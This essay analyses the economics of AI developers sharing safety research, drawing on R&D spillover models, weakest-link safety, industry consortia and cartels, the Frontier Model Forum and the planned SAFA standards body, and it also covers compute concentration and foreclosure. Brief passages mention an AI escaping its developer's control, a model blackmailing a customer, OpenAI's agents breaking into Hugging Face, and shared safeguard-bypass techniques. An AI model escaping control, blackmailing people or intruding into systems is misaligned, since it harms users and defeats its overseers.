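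AI developers have so far agreed only to share results, not to set research budgets together, and the difference matters. In a correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) treat a β of 1 as perfect communication, for example in a joint laboratory. Suppose two firms that start with a β of 0.2 agree to share everything but keep separate budgets. Each then cuts its research from 2.63 units to 1.43. Even with full use of the other's findings, each firm's costs fall by only 2.86, compared with 3.16 before the agreement, so sharing without a spending commitment does slightly more harm than good in this example. If the firms also set their budgets together, each does 4 units of research and its costs fall by 8.

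Sharing looks more promising in a later model, *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, in which firms run joint and private research side by side and information from the joint work makes the private work more productive. Joint research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total, and its share is larger when spillovers are larger. Safety research could well behave like this, since a company that learns a new way to read a model's internals has to do more work to apply it to its own models.

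The spillover, β, also depends on the kind of research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect generic research to spread more easily than work on a specific product. A general method for detecting deception probably has a high β, while a filter tuned to one company's chatbot probably has a low one. Joint budgets therefore look more promising for the general method.

Firms that decide together still ignore harm to outsiders. The model's social optimum also counts only the two firms and their customers. Even so, with a β of 0.2, it is 4.69 units of research per firm, well above either result in the table. Two developers that pooled their safety budgets would consider the benefit to each other, but not the benefit to a hospital that someone might attack with one of their models.

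### The best effort, the sum of efforts and the weakest effort

How much free riding matters depends on how the developers' efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian builds on a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and compares systems whose safety depends on the best effort, the sum of everyone's efforts or the weakest effort. In his example, a city defended by several walls, one behind another, depends only on the highest, but if it has a single wall of uneven height, attackers will climb it at its lowest point.

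Suppose three developers would do 9, 6 and 3 units of safety work if each were on its own. The amounts differ because some developers would lose more from a disaster or can do the work more cheaply. A fourth developer, which would do only 1 unit, may join them.

| What decides everyone's safety | Who does the work | Safety with three developers | Safety with the fourth | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
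| The best effort | Only the developer that wants 9 | 9 | 9 | Discovering a safety method that anyone can copy |
| The sum of efforts | Only the developer that wants 9 | 9 | 9 | Spotting criminals who use several companies' models |
| The weakest effort | Everyone, at the lowest level anyone wants | 3 | 1 | Refusing to help someone make a biological weapon |

When safety depends on the sum of developers' efforts, the developer that values safety most does all the work, because once it has supplied 9 units nobody else wants more. This result comes from Varian's assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. If the work gets harder as one company does more of it, the others will contribute something. The total would still be too low, because each developer considers only its own benefit.

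When everyone is only as safe as the least careful developer makes them, the others cannot free ride, but they also have no reason to do more than it does. Safety is then limited by the developer that cares least about it or finds it most expensive, and each new entrant may be worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that good intentions are not enough, because the more developers act separately on imperfect knowledge, the more likely it is that one of them does something harmful by mistake.

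Many of the most serious AI risks fit the weakest-effort case. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen will choose the most poorly guarded model that is capable enough, which may not belong to a well-known developer. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. An AI escaping its developer's control also fits this case if a single escape is enough to cause a disaster. Searching widely used software for flaws is closer to a sum of efforts, since each team finds some that the others missed.

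Safety research may be a best-effort problem, in which one developer's discovery is enough for the whole industry, while adoption is a weakest-effort problem, in which everyone stays in danger until the least careful developer uses the discovery. This gives the leading developer a selfish reason to share its research. If the least careful developer has a safety level of 3, and the leader's method makes safety work cheap enough for that developer to choose 5, everyone's safety rises from 3 to 5, including the leader's. The leader might even gain by paying the least careful developer to use the method.

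Moving first also helps when safety depends on the developer that makes the least effort. If every developer expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is a stable outcome. But a developer that visibly commits to a high standard can expect the others to match it, up to the level the least willing one accepts. A legal standard of care can raise that level. Varian finds that in this case, holding firms liable for every failure doesn't generally produce the right amount of care, but holding them liable only when they fall below a set standard can.

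### Chipmakers and carmakers that pooled research

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing market share formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, with $100 million a year from the US government. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used the accounts of American chipmakers to test two explanations of what such a consortium does. It might commit its members to spend more on research that benefits them all, or it might let them share results and stop paying for the same work twice. The earlier working paper, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, reports that members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, which is three times the subsidy and an average of about $21 million each. This cut supports the sharing explanation.

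Members that spent less did not necessarily learn less, because they may have learned more from each dollar. The accounts don't show whether they did. Another study of the consortium, described in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), did not measure the effect on members' own research or the return to society. By contrast, Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found in 1998 that Japanese companies that often joined government-backed consortia spent more on research and got more out of it.

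SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium, resembles a safety consortium in that a small group of rivals worked on methods they could all use. But a chipmaker that cut its research too far would have made worse chips and lost customers, while an AI developer that cut its safety research too far might not notice any problem until an accident. Spending the savings from shared research on a stronger model may also endanger people, whereas spending them on a faster chip did not.

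Pollution from cars is a closer match, because most of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the car. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since at least 1953 to hold back devices that clean exhaust. They had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on such devices without royalties. The complaint alleged that they had also agreed to install the devices only on a common schedule, so that no company would get ahead.

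The carmakers told California in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust devices before the 1967 models. Later that year the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which meant the 1966 models would need them. The carmakers then announced that their own devices would be ready for the 1966 models after all. The case ended in October 1969 with a settlement in which they admitted nothing but agreed to stop restraining one another's work on pollution and to license the patents for free.

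The 1969 case shows a weakness in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's finding that, when spillovers are high, firms do more research if they decide together. Firms do so in the model because research makes them money. Cleaner exhaust mostly cost the carmakers money, so their best joint decision was to do as little as they could. AI developers would have the same incentive with any safety measure that protects third parties and slows the product.

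European carmakers did something similar decades later. For more than five years, engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group met to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The companies agreed on the size of the tanks and on how much fluid the cars would use, and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made that possible. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW about €373 million and the Volkswagen group about €502 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

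The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' joint work, including a common filler neck for the tank and quality standards for the fluid. An AI safety agreement could likewise set a common format for reporting incidents, or a minimum set of tests, as long as each developer stayed free to do more. A secret agreement to do no more would be harder to detect than it was with diesel cars, because engineers could show how clean the exhaust could have been, and there is not yet a way to show how safe an AI model could have been.

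### What a developer does when safety gets cheaper

Even when sharing gives every developer a better safety method, each one decides what to do with the savings. If a developer has been paying 100 for 50 units of safety and a shared method halves the price, it can buy the same 50 units for 50 or keep spending 100 and get 100 units.

| Response | Spending on safety | Safety obtained | Saving | Result |
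|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the budget | 100 | 100 units | 0 | Twice as much safety |
| Keep the target | 50 | 50 units | 50 | As safe as before, at half the cost |
| Keep the target and build a stronger model with the saving | 50 | 50 units, but the stronger model needs 70 | 0 | Less safe than before |

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that a developer's choice of safety methods depends on why it spends on safety. A developer that takes the risks seriously but feels rushed by a competitor will look for the largest reduction in risk for a given cost, so cheaper methods help it directly. A developer that acts under pressure from regulators, its staff or the public mainly wants to satisfy them. It may keep paying for a method they recognise and ignore a better one they have never heard of.

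A developer under that kind of pressure is likely to keep the same target and spend less on meeting it. Outsiders would then have to raise the target as methods improve, the way many governments tighten pollution limits. Redwood's author also favours methods that would still work when used by a company that isn't very sincere about them. Those are probably the most valuable methods to share with reluctant competitors.

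Racing pushes developers towards the table's last row. The compute-pricing model from earlier shows by how much if a shared method doubles A, which measures how well developers turn compute into safety. Take two identical developers that each start with nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, with α and that model's β both at 0.5 and θ at 1. If they changed nothing else, each developer's odds would double to 18 to one, and the chance that either causes a disaster would fall from 19 to 10 percent. But because each now has less to fear from a stronger AI model, it cuts its safety compute by 29 percent and uses 17 percent more for performance. The odds end up at about 14 to one, and the chance of a disaster at 13 percent. This shift cancels almost a third of the reduction in risk, but the method still makes everyone safer.

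In some circumstances, sharing safety research could increase the overall risk of disaster. A 2022 paper by Robert Trager and co-authors on the trade-off between safety and performance examines when an insight that makes safety easier to achieve leads developers to accept more danger overall. This could happen if the insight encourages new developers to enter the race. Suppose two developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 9.8 percent. A shared method lowers each developer's chance to 3 percent, but it also reassures a third company enough to enter, with a 5 percent chance of its own. The total chance rises to 10.6 percent.

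The effect of sharing safety research depends on what developers share and with whom. A warning about a new way around safeguards gives developers little reason to speed up, but a method that removes the main obstacle to releasing a stronger model might give them one. Developers should share such a method together with a commitment on testing or pace.

### Shared blame as a reason to share

According to a 2026 argument, developers have good commercial reasons to share safety work while keeping capability work secret. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude can, and the customer switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails the customer, Anthropic cannot easily show that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may avoid AI altogether. Customers can also recover from a model's incompetence by trying another model, but they can't recover from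 a catastrophe that way. Developers therefore want their rivals to be safe but not capable. The argument also implies that developers will spend too little on safety, because each receives only part of the benefit.

A developer benefits from research that prevents a rival's accident, even if the developer learns nothing from the research. This benefit works like a higher spillover in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where the spillover is the extent to which one firm's R&D also lowers its rival's costs.

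A developer's incentive to share safety research with a competitor depends on how customers react to the competitor's failures. Suppose an accident at developer B sends 30 of B's customers to developer A, but frightens 50 of A's own customers away from AI. A loses 20 customers overall, so it would want to give B a tool to prevent the accident. If B's model only insults people, A might gain the same 30 customers and lose only 5, so it would rather not share the methods that make its own model more polite. The argument for sharing is therefore much stronger for frightening failures than for ordinary ones. One objection is that much safety work only teaches models which requests to refuse, and customers notice refusals and can compare them between companies. Others think this description of safety work is out of date.

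Some of the evidence fits this argument. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and that developers will take too little care because their competitors would bear most of the cost. Anthropic has warned its investors of a similar risk. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary use of Claude but still published the two companies' joint safety tests. That is close to what the argument predicts, although the tests cost little compared with either company's research.

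The nuclear industry's reaction also fits the argument. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they share operating experience and inspect one another's plants. Like AI developers, the utilities had a common reputation to protect. But most of them had local monopolies and few customers to take from one another, while AI developers compete for the same customers.

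Customers' reactions so far give less support to the idea that one developer's accident hurts the others. In the quarter when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent. Businesses did not give up on AI, but the incident is a weak test because it physically hurt nobody. An accident may instead hurt other developers through politics, since it can lead to regulation of the whole industry. A better test would track every developer's sales after each serious incident and compare incidents that frightened the public with those that only embarrassed a company.

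### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers' main formal arrangement for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that several of them founded in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement that covers information of three sorts, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

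- weaknesses in models, such as a form of words that gets around their safeguards
- threats, such as the methods of people who try to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Only members can see the information. The Forum had earlier tried a looser version, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published ways around safeguards or OpenAI reported on people misusing its models.

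The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of techniques for getting around safeguards, and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, which include xAI and the Chinese developers. That would address a gap, since a criminal who fails with one company's model can go to another's.

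It is hard to judge how much this has achieved, because the Forum's account gives no number of reports and no example of a harm that one prevented. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of developers that keep safety research private, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the Forum enforces it, if it does. It also suggests that a private channel could have an advantage, since a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send rivals findings that they would not approve for publication.

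The agreement doesn't appear to require members to spend anything on research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, sharing without such a requirement leads each firm to do less research. This danger is probably small for the information the Forum handles, because a company needs to find attackers on its own service whether or not it shares what it learns. It would be larger if members began to share expensive research on controlling their models. So far the Forum has put little money into joint work. Meserole, its executive director, said in June 2026 that it had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations since it was founded. By comparison, the earlier rough estimate is that Anthropic used about $360 million of compute for safety research in six months.

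Lawyers may be holding back some of the sharing. Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) also calls for clearer protections and recommends learning from computer security, where companies have exchanged information about attackers for much longer.

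### The talks of September 2026

The three leading developers also discussed a more ambitious step, a common standards body for AI safety. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that these talks began before Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development on September 12. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an exemption from competition law, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, adds that Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

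The planned body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A government agency supervises that organisation, and most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law. But the three developers intend to start SAFA without government oversight, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

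*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 (in Chinese), gives a fuller account of the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before models go into use, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how developers should keep their existing promises. The planners disagreed about whether it should run tests itself. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

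Most of these plans concern minimum standards rather than joint research. Minimum standards suit risks whose outcome depends on the weakest safety effort, provided the least careful developers take part. But the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although a model that became capable enough could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA's rules could keep smaller competitors out (see the next section).

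Meta signed the White House accord on September 29. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* highlights a line in the accord saying the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". It suggests this line could matter more than the accord's four safety commitments if it lets competitors discuss safety without breaking competition law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down.

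Officials met the accord's signatories on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The companies are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments are useful, but they cover only what each company does by itself.

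In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a French-led declaration with several governments and other companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that the signatories promised to warn others early of serious incidents involving computer attacks or loss of control over AI. It also quotes a law professor who expects such promises to fail without regulators to follow them up. Google and Meta, two of the five main American developers, had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

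None of the published terms commits a developer to a joint research budget, the step that made sharing productive in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. If Anthropic alone gave 1 percent of the compute it uses for training, research and its own use of Claude, the contribution would be worth about $120 million a year, based on its use in the first half of 2026. That is roughly twelve times what the Forum had allocated in almost three years.

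## Whether exchange concentrates the industry

Trade can keep a small developer in business or make it dependent on a larger one. A deal often does both, because it spreads one kind of control without changing who holds another.

### Owning compute, using it and selling models

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, own 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the industry's compute, respectively. The HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 3,000. It would be 10,000 if one developer owned all the compute. A then rents 15 percent of the industry's compute to D. Customers like B's model best.

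| Developer | Share of compute owned | Share of compute used after the lease | Share of model sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| D | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 2,550 | 3,750 |

The lease makes the use of compute less concentrated but doesn't change who owns it. Sales are more concentrated than either compute use or ownership, because customers can choose the same model no matter how evenly the developers divide the chips.

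The lower figure for use can be misleading if A can end the lease at short notice, as SpaceX will be able to do with Anthropic from early 2027. D might need six months to find other chips. If D wins too many of A's customers, A can give notice, and the shares return to 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent before D has found a replacement. A may never have to do this, because D knows the risk and will avoid provoking A. It therefore makes sense to count compute on a short lease as the owner's when judging who controls the industry. If A had signed for ten years with no right to end the lease early, D would effectively control the chips until the lease ended.

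The research group Epoch AI estimates both use and ownership of compute in the real industry. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's compute was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind's to 1.58 million, Anthropic's to 1.19 million, Meta's to 1.00 million and that of SpaceX's AI business to 0.62 million. If these five were the whole market, its HHI would be about 2,220, not far above the 2,000 of a market split equally among five developers. But the estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

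OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three largest users of AI compute, but they own very little of the hardware they use and depend on the companies that own it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held the most, and Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute.

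A lease makes compute use less concentrated only when the tenant uses less compute than the landlord's own AI business. SpaceX's leases have the opposite effect to the example, because SpaceX is the smallest of the five users and rents to larger ones. If SpaceX gave up the equivalent of 200,000 H100s to Anthropic and 100,000 to Google DeepMind, and nothing else changed, the HHI for compute use would rise from about 2,220 to 2,370.

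Sales figures can also hide a developer's dependence on its competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, up from 11 percent in 2023. By Reuters' calculation, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Those sales would count toward Anthropic's market share, even though these two competitors dealt with many of the customers and collected their payments.

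### How exchange lets more developers compete

OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, mostly in other companies' data centres. If it had needed to build everything first, it would have had to raise tens of billions of dollars before it had enough customers to justify the spending. A developer that rents can pay part of the cost from sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without owning data centres, though both had cloud companies as early investors, which most start-ups do not.

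Paid access to a leading developer's models can also narrow its lead, and internal model transparency would probably narrow it further.

Outside safety suppliers matter most to small developers because much of the cost of safety work is fixed. A testing team that costs $50 million a year uses 0.5 percent of revenue at a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent at one that earns $500 million. If the smaller developer can buy comparable tests for $10 million, its share falls to 2 percent.

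None of this removes the cost of training a frontier model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that this cost pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Suppose training costs $10 billion, each unit of service costs $1 to provide, and customers want 20 billion units. One company could supply them at an average cost of $1.50 per unit. If two companies each trained a model and split the market equally, the average would be $2, and with four it would be $3. Scarce data and talent, and the advantages of being first, also push the market towards concentration.

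Vipra and Korinek wrote when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Anthropic and others have since caught up, and several companies now train models at or near the frontier, so the pressure towards monopoly has not yet produced one. Investors have been willing to fund several expensive training programmes at once. If they stopped, fixed costs could quickly reduce the number of developers. Vipra and Korinek also expected strong competition among models some way behind the frontier, and this part of their forecast has been more accurate.

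### Foreclosure and raising rivals' costs

A company that supplies its competitors could harm them by refusing or degrading the supply they depend on, which is called foreclosure. In the 1970s, lawyers and economists of the Chicago school, including Robert Bork, doubted that this would often be profitable. Suppose one company owns all the compute and also sells its own AI service. Customers will pay 10 for the service, the compute costs the owner 4, and running the model costs the owner 3 but a more efficient rival only 2. If the owner shuts the rival out, it earns 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If it instead rents the rival the compute for just under 8, which leaves the rival a small profit, it earns almost 4, so it does better by supplying the rival.

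Later economists looked for conditions under which the argument fails. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) points out that a company can profit from making its competitors less efficient even if they all survive. Suppose a developer sells 100 units at a price of 10 and a cost of 8 each, for a profit of 200. It then overpays for exclusive contracts for scarce chips, which raises its own unit cost to 8.50 and its rivals' costs by more. The rivals cut their output, and the market price rises to 11. If the developer still sells 100 units, its profit is 250. The tactic is profitable as long as the price rises by more than the developer's average cost does. Unlike selling below cost to ruin a rival, it does not require years of losses first.

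Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop applied this reasoning to supply chains in 1990. In their model, two suppliers serve two competing producers. One supplier merges with a producer and stops selling to the other producer, so the second supplier can charge that producer more. Similarly, if Google stopped renting chips to Anthropic, Amazon could charge Anthropic more. The economist David Reiffen objected that the merged company would want to win back the lost customer as soon as the other supplier raised its price, so the refusal would not last unless something made it hard to reverse.

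In AI, the cost of switching suppliers could concentrate the industry. Software written for one type of AI chip often has to be rewritten for another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and seems to have still been moving them 17 months later. A developer in that position would have to pay more or go short of compute for a long time, even if the first supplier changed its mind.

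Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole described a different motive, also in 1990. A compute owner might promise one developer that chips will stay scarce for everyone else, and charge it a high price for that. But once that developer has signed, the owner can earn more by quietly renting to a second. The first developer foresees this and refuses the high price. If the owner buys the first developer, renting chips to the second takes profit from its own subsidiary, so it has a reason to limit those rentals.

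Cloud companies usually own only part of the developers they supply. A partial stake can protect the developer the supplier invests in and endanger others. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company sells its own model and owns 14 percent of a partner. Renting compute to the partner would add 100 to the partner's profit, while renting it to an independent start-up would reduce the partner's profit by 50.

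| Effect on the cloud company's profit | Rent to the partner | Rent to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the compute | +20 | +20 |
| Sales its own model loses | −30 | −15 |
| Total without a stake | −10, so it refuses | +5, so it rents |
| 14 percent of the partner's gain or loss | +14 | −7 |
| Total with the stake | +4, so it rents | −2, so it refuses |

The largest developers do not currently seem to face much foreclosure. Google rents its own chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and OpenAI can now buy from Microsoft's rivals. Developers that cannot commit to spending billions have much less protection. They are also harder to observe, because market-share figures leave out start-ups that never obtained enough compute.

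### Who holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's October 2025 restructuring and 24 percent by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI's original nonprofit received 26 percent in the restructuring, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Amazon, Anthropic's long-standing partner, put $50 billion into OpenAI in 2026. Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

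| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 24 percent | A stake that brought a gain of $3.2 billion in one quarter |
| Amazon | Roughly 5 percent | 14.7 percent, without votes |
| Google | None reported | 13.7 percent, without votes |

The figure for Amazon's share of OpenAI comes from Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. The gain on Microsoft's Anthropic stake comes from Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). The Anthropic percentages come from a filing made shortly before its shares began trading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* adds that Amazon's stake in Anthropic would be 23.8 percent if all its convertible notes became shares, but a cap on its ownership currently prevents that. Anthropic's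 founders keep control through a separate class of shares.

A stake without votes still affects the investor's incentives. Amazon now gains when either OpenAI or Anthropic does well, and loses if one only takes customers from the other. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher on the average route because the same funds owned shares in competing airlines, although other economists dispute the result. If common owners could soften competition between AI developers, prices would probably rise, but those owners would also have less reason to want one developer to cut corners on safety to beat another. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, which limits both effects there, so any influence they have must come mainly from supplying Anthropic and selling its models.

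That position may matter more than the shares. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in one quarter of 2026, nearly 11 percent of its revenue for the quarter. OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft a fifth of its own revenue under a capped agreement that runs to 2030, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. Microsoft therefore earns more when OpenAI sells more, even if Microsoft's own products lose the sale.

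### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff learned, mostly from documents dated up to September 2024. It covers three partnerships and anonymizes many details to protect trade secrets.

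The documents show how much a supplier can learn about a developer it competes with. At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers. One described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what hardware AI would need. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. In another case, employees worked inside the partner company, and one of the companies called them the main means of transferring technical knowledge. One company wrote of the risk that cloud partners would end up "cloning" a developer's research.

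Developers received discounted compute, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' customers, but the cloud companies' investments came with conditions. Anthropic's 2023 agreement required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount Amazon had first agreed to invest. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and some restricted the developer's use of other suppliers.

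The study mentions smaller developers mainly as companies waiting for chips. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. A cloud company also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking most of its scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. This is direct evidence that terms suited to large developers left others short, but not evidence of foreclosure, because a cloud company with too few chips would have favoured its best customers anyway.

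FTC staff also listed possible effects on competition, including the risk that a cloud company would limit compute for developers other than its partner. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts but objected to that list as speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. The objection is fair with respect to effects, and the staff themselves wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond their scope. But it does not weaken the documents' evidence about the flow of information.

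Parts of the study are also out of date. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In October 2025, OpenAI gained more freedom to buy compute from other providers, but in return it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so it still can't buy all its compute elsewhere.

In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments in AI models that involved Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It worried that these companies could restrict access to compute and data, steer customers towards their own AI services, and use partnerships to strengthen their existing positions.

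The CMA did not block the individual deals it examined. It found that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to fall under its merger rules, and that Google's deal had not given it material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not taken control of it. These decisions depended on legal thresholds, so they do not show that the partnerships are harmless. In a separate inquiry into cloud computing, the CMA concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British market, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. An AI developer has more bargaining power than most of those customers, but it would also have more to move if it switched.

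### Safety rules that only large developers can afford

Critics of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI fear that if the leading developers write the safety rules, they may also raise rivals' costs by choosing rules that are cheap for them and expensive for smaller competitors. Small coal mine owners similarly alleged, in a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, that large companies and the miners' union had agreed on high wages to drive them out of business. Large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so a wage increase hurt them less.

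Compulsory testing could also concentrate the industry, even if nobody intends it to, because its fixed cost is hardest for the smallest developers to bear. Weaker tests for small developers would not be acceptable, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whoever makes it. Regulators could instead apply the rules only above a certain level of capability, or have a common fund pay for the tests. If large developers supported both measures, outsiders would have a reason to trust their motives.

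Vipra and Korinek list regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the bodies meant to regulate them, among the dangers of a concentrated market. An industry body that starts without government oversight is especially vulnerable because the companies it regulates also decide who can join.

### The dispute over concentration and safety

People who worry most about an AI race tend to see some benefit in having fewer developers in it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described earlier, splitting the same resources among more firms makes a catastrophe more likely. Experts often make a similar argument without a formal model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds and quotes one who reconsidered their scores after concluding that quite severe harms could be traced to competition that led companies to cut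 corners.

A large company also bears more of the damage it causes. Suppose a serious accident would cost the AI industry 100 in lost business and new regulation, and a precaution against it costs 60. With five equal developers, each would lose 20 in the accident, so none would pay for the precaution alone. A monopolist would lose the whole 100, so it would pay. It could also spend an extra six months on testing without losing customers to a rival. Governments would have one company to inspect and one set of weights to protect from theft. On this view, a merger would lead to precautions and longer testing that competitors struggle to agree on because nobody can check their promises.

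The argument that a monopoly would be safer weakens if the company still has a rival elsewhere. Chinese developers are not far behind, so a merger among the American ones might leave a race between two sides, the most dangerous number of competitors in Polborn's earlier model. Even a company that owned the whole industry would consider only its own losses, not the public's.

Competition can also make companies safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competitive pressure need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change its effect. A bank that finds one model leaking data can move to another, but if there is only one supplier, it can only complain or give up AI. The net effect of monopoly on safety depends on which failures matter most, because a monopolist has less reason to prevent failures that customers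 can see and compare, but more reason to prevent rare disasters that would discredit the whole industry.

A single model, like a single safety tool, can also spread one fault to everyone at once. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If one model serves the whole economy, there is a 5 percent chance each year that everything that depends on it fails together. With five independent models that each serve a fifth of the economy, at least one failure is more likely, but each failure affects only 20 percent of users. If damage grows in proportion to the number of users affected, the expected loss is the same. If it grows with the square of that number, perhaps because hospitals and banks that still work can help those that don't, the single model's expected loss is five times as large.

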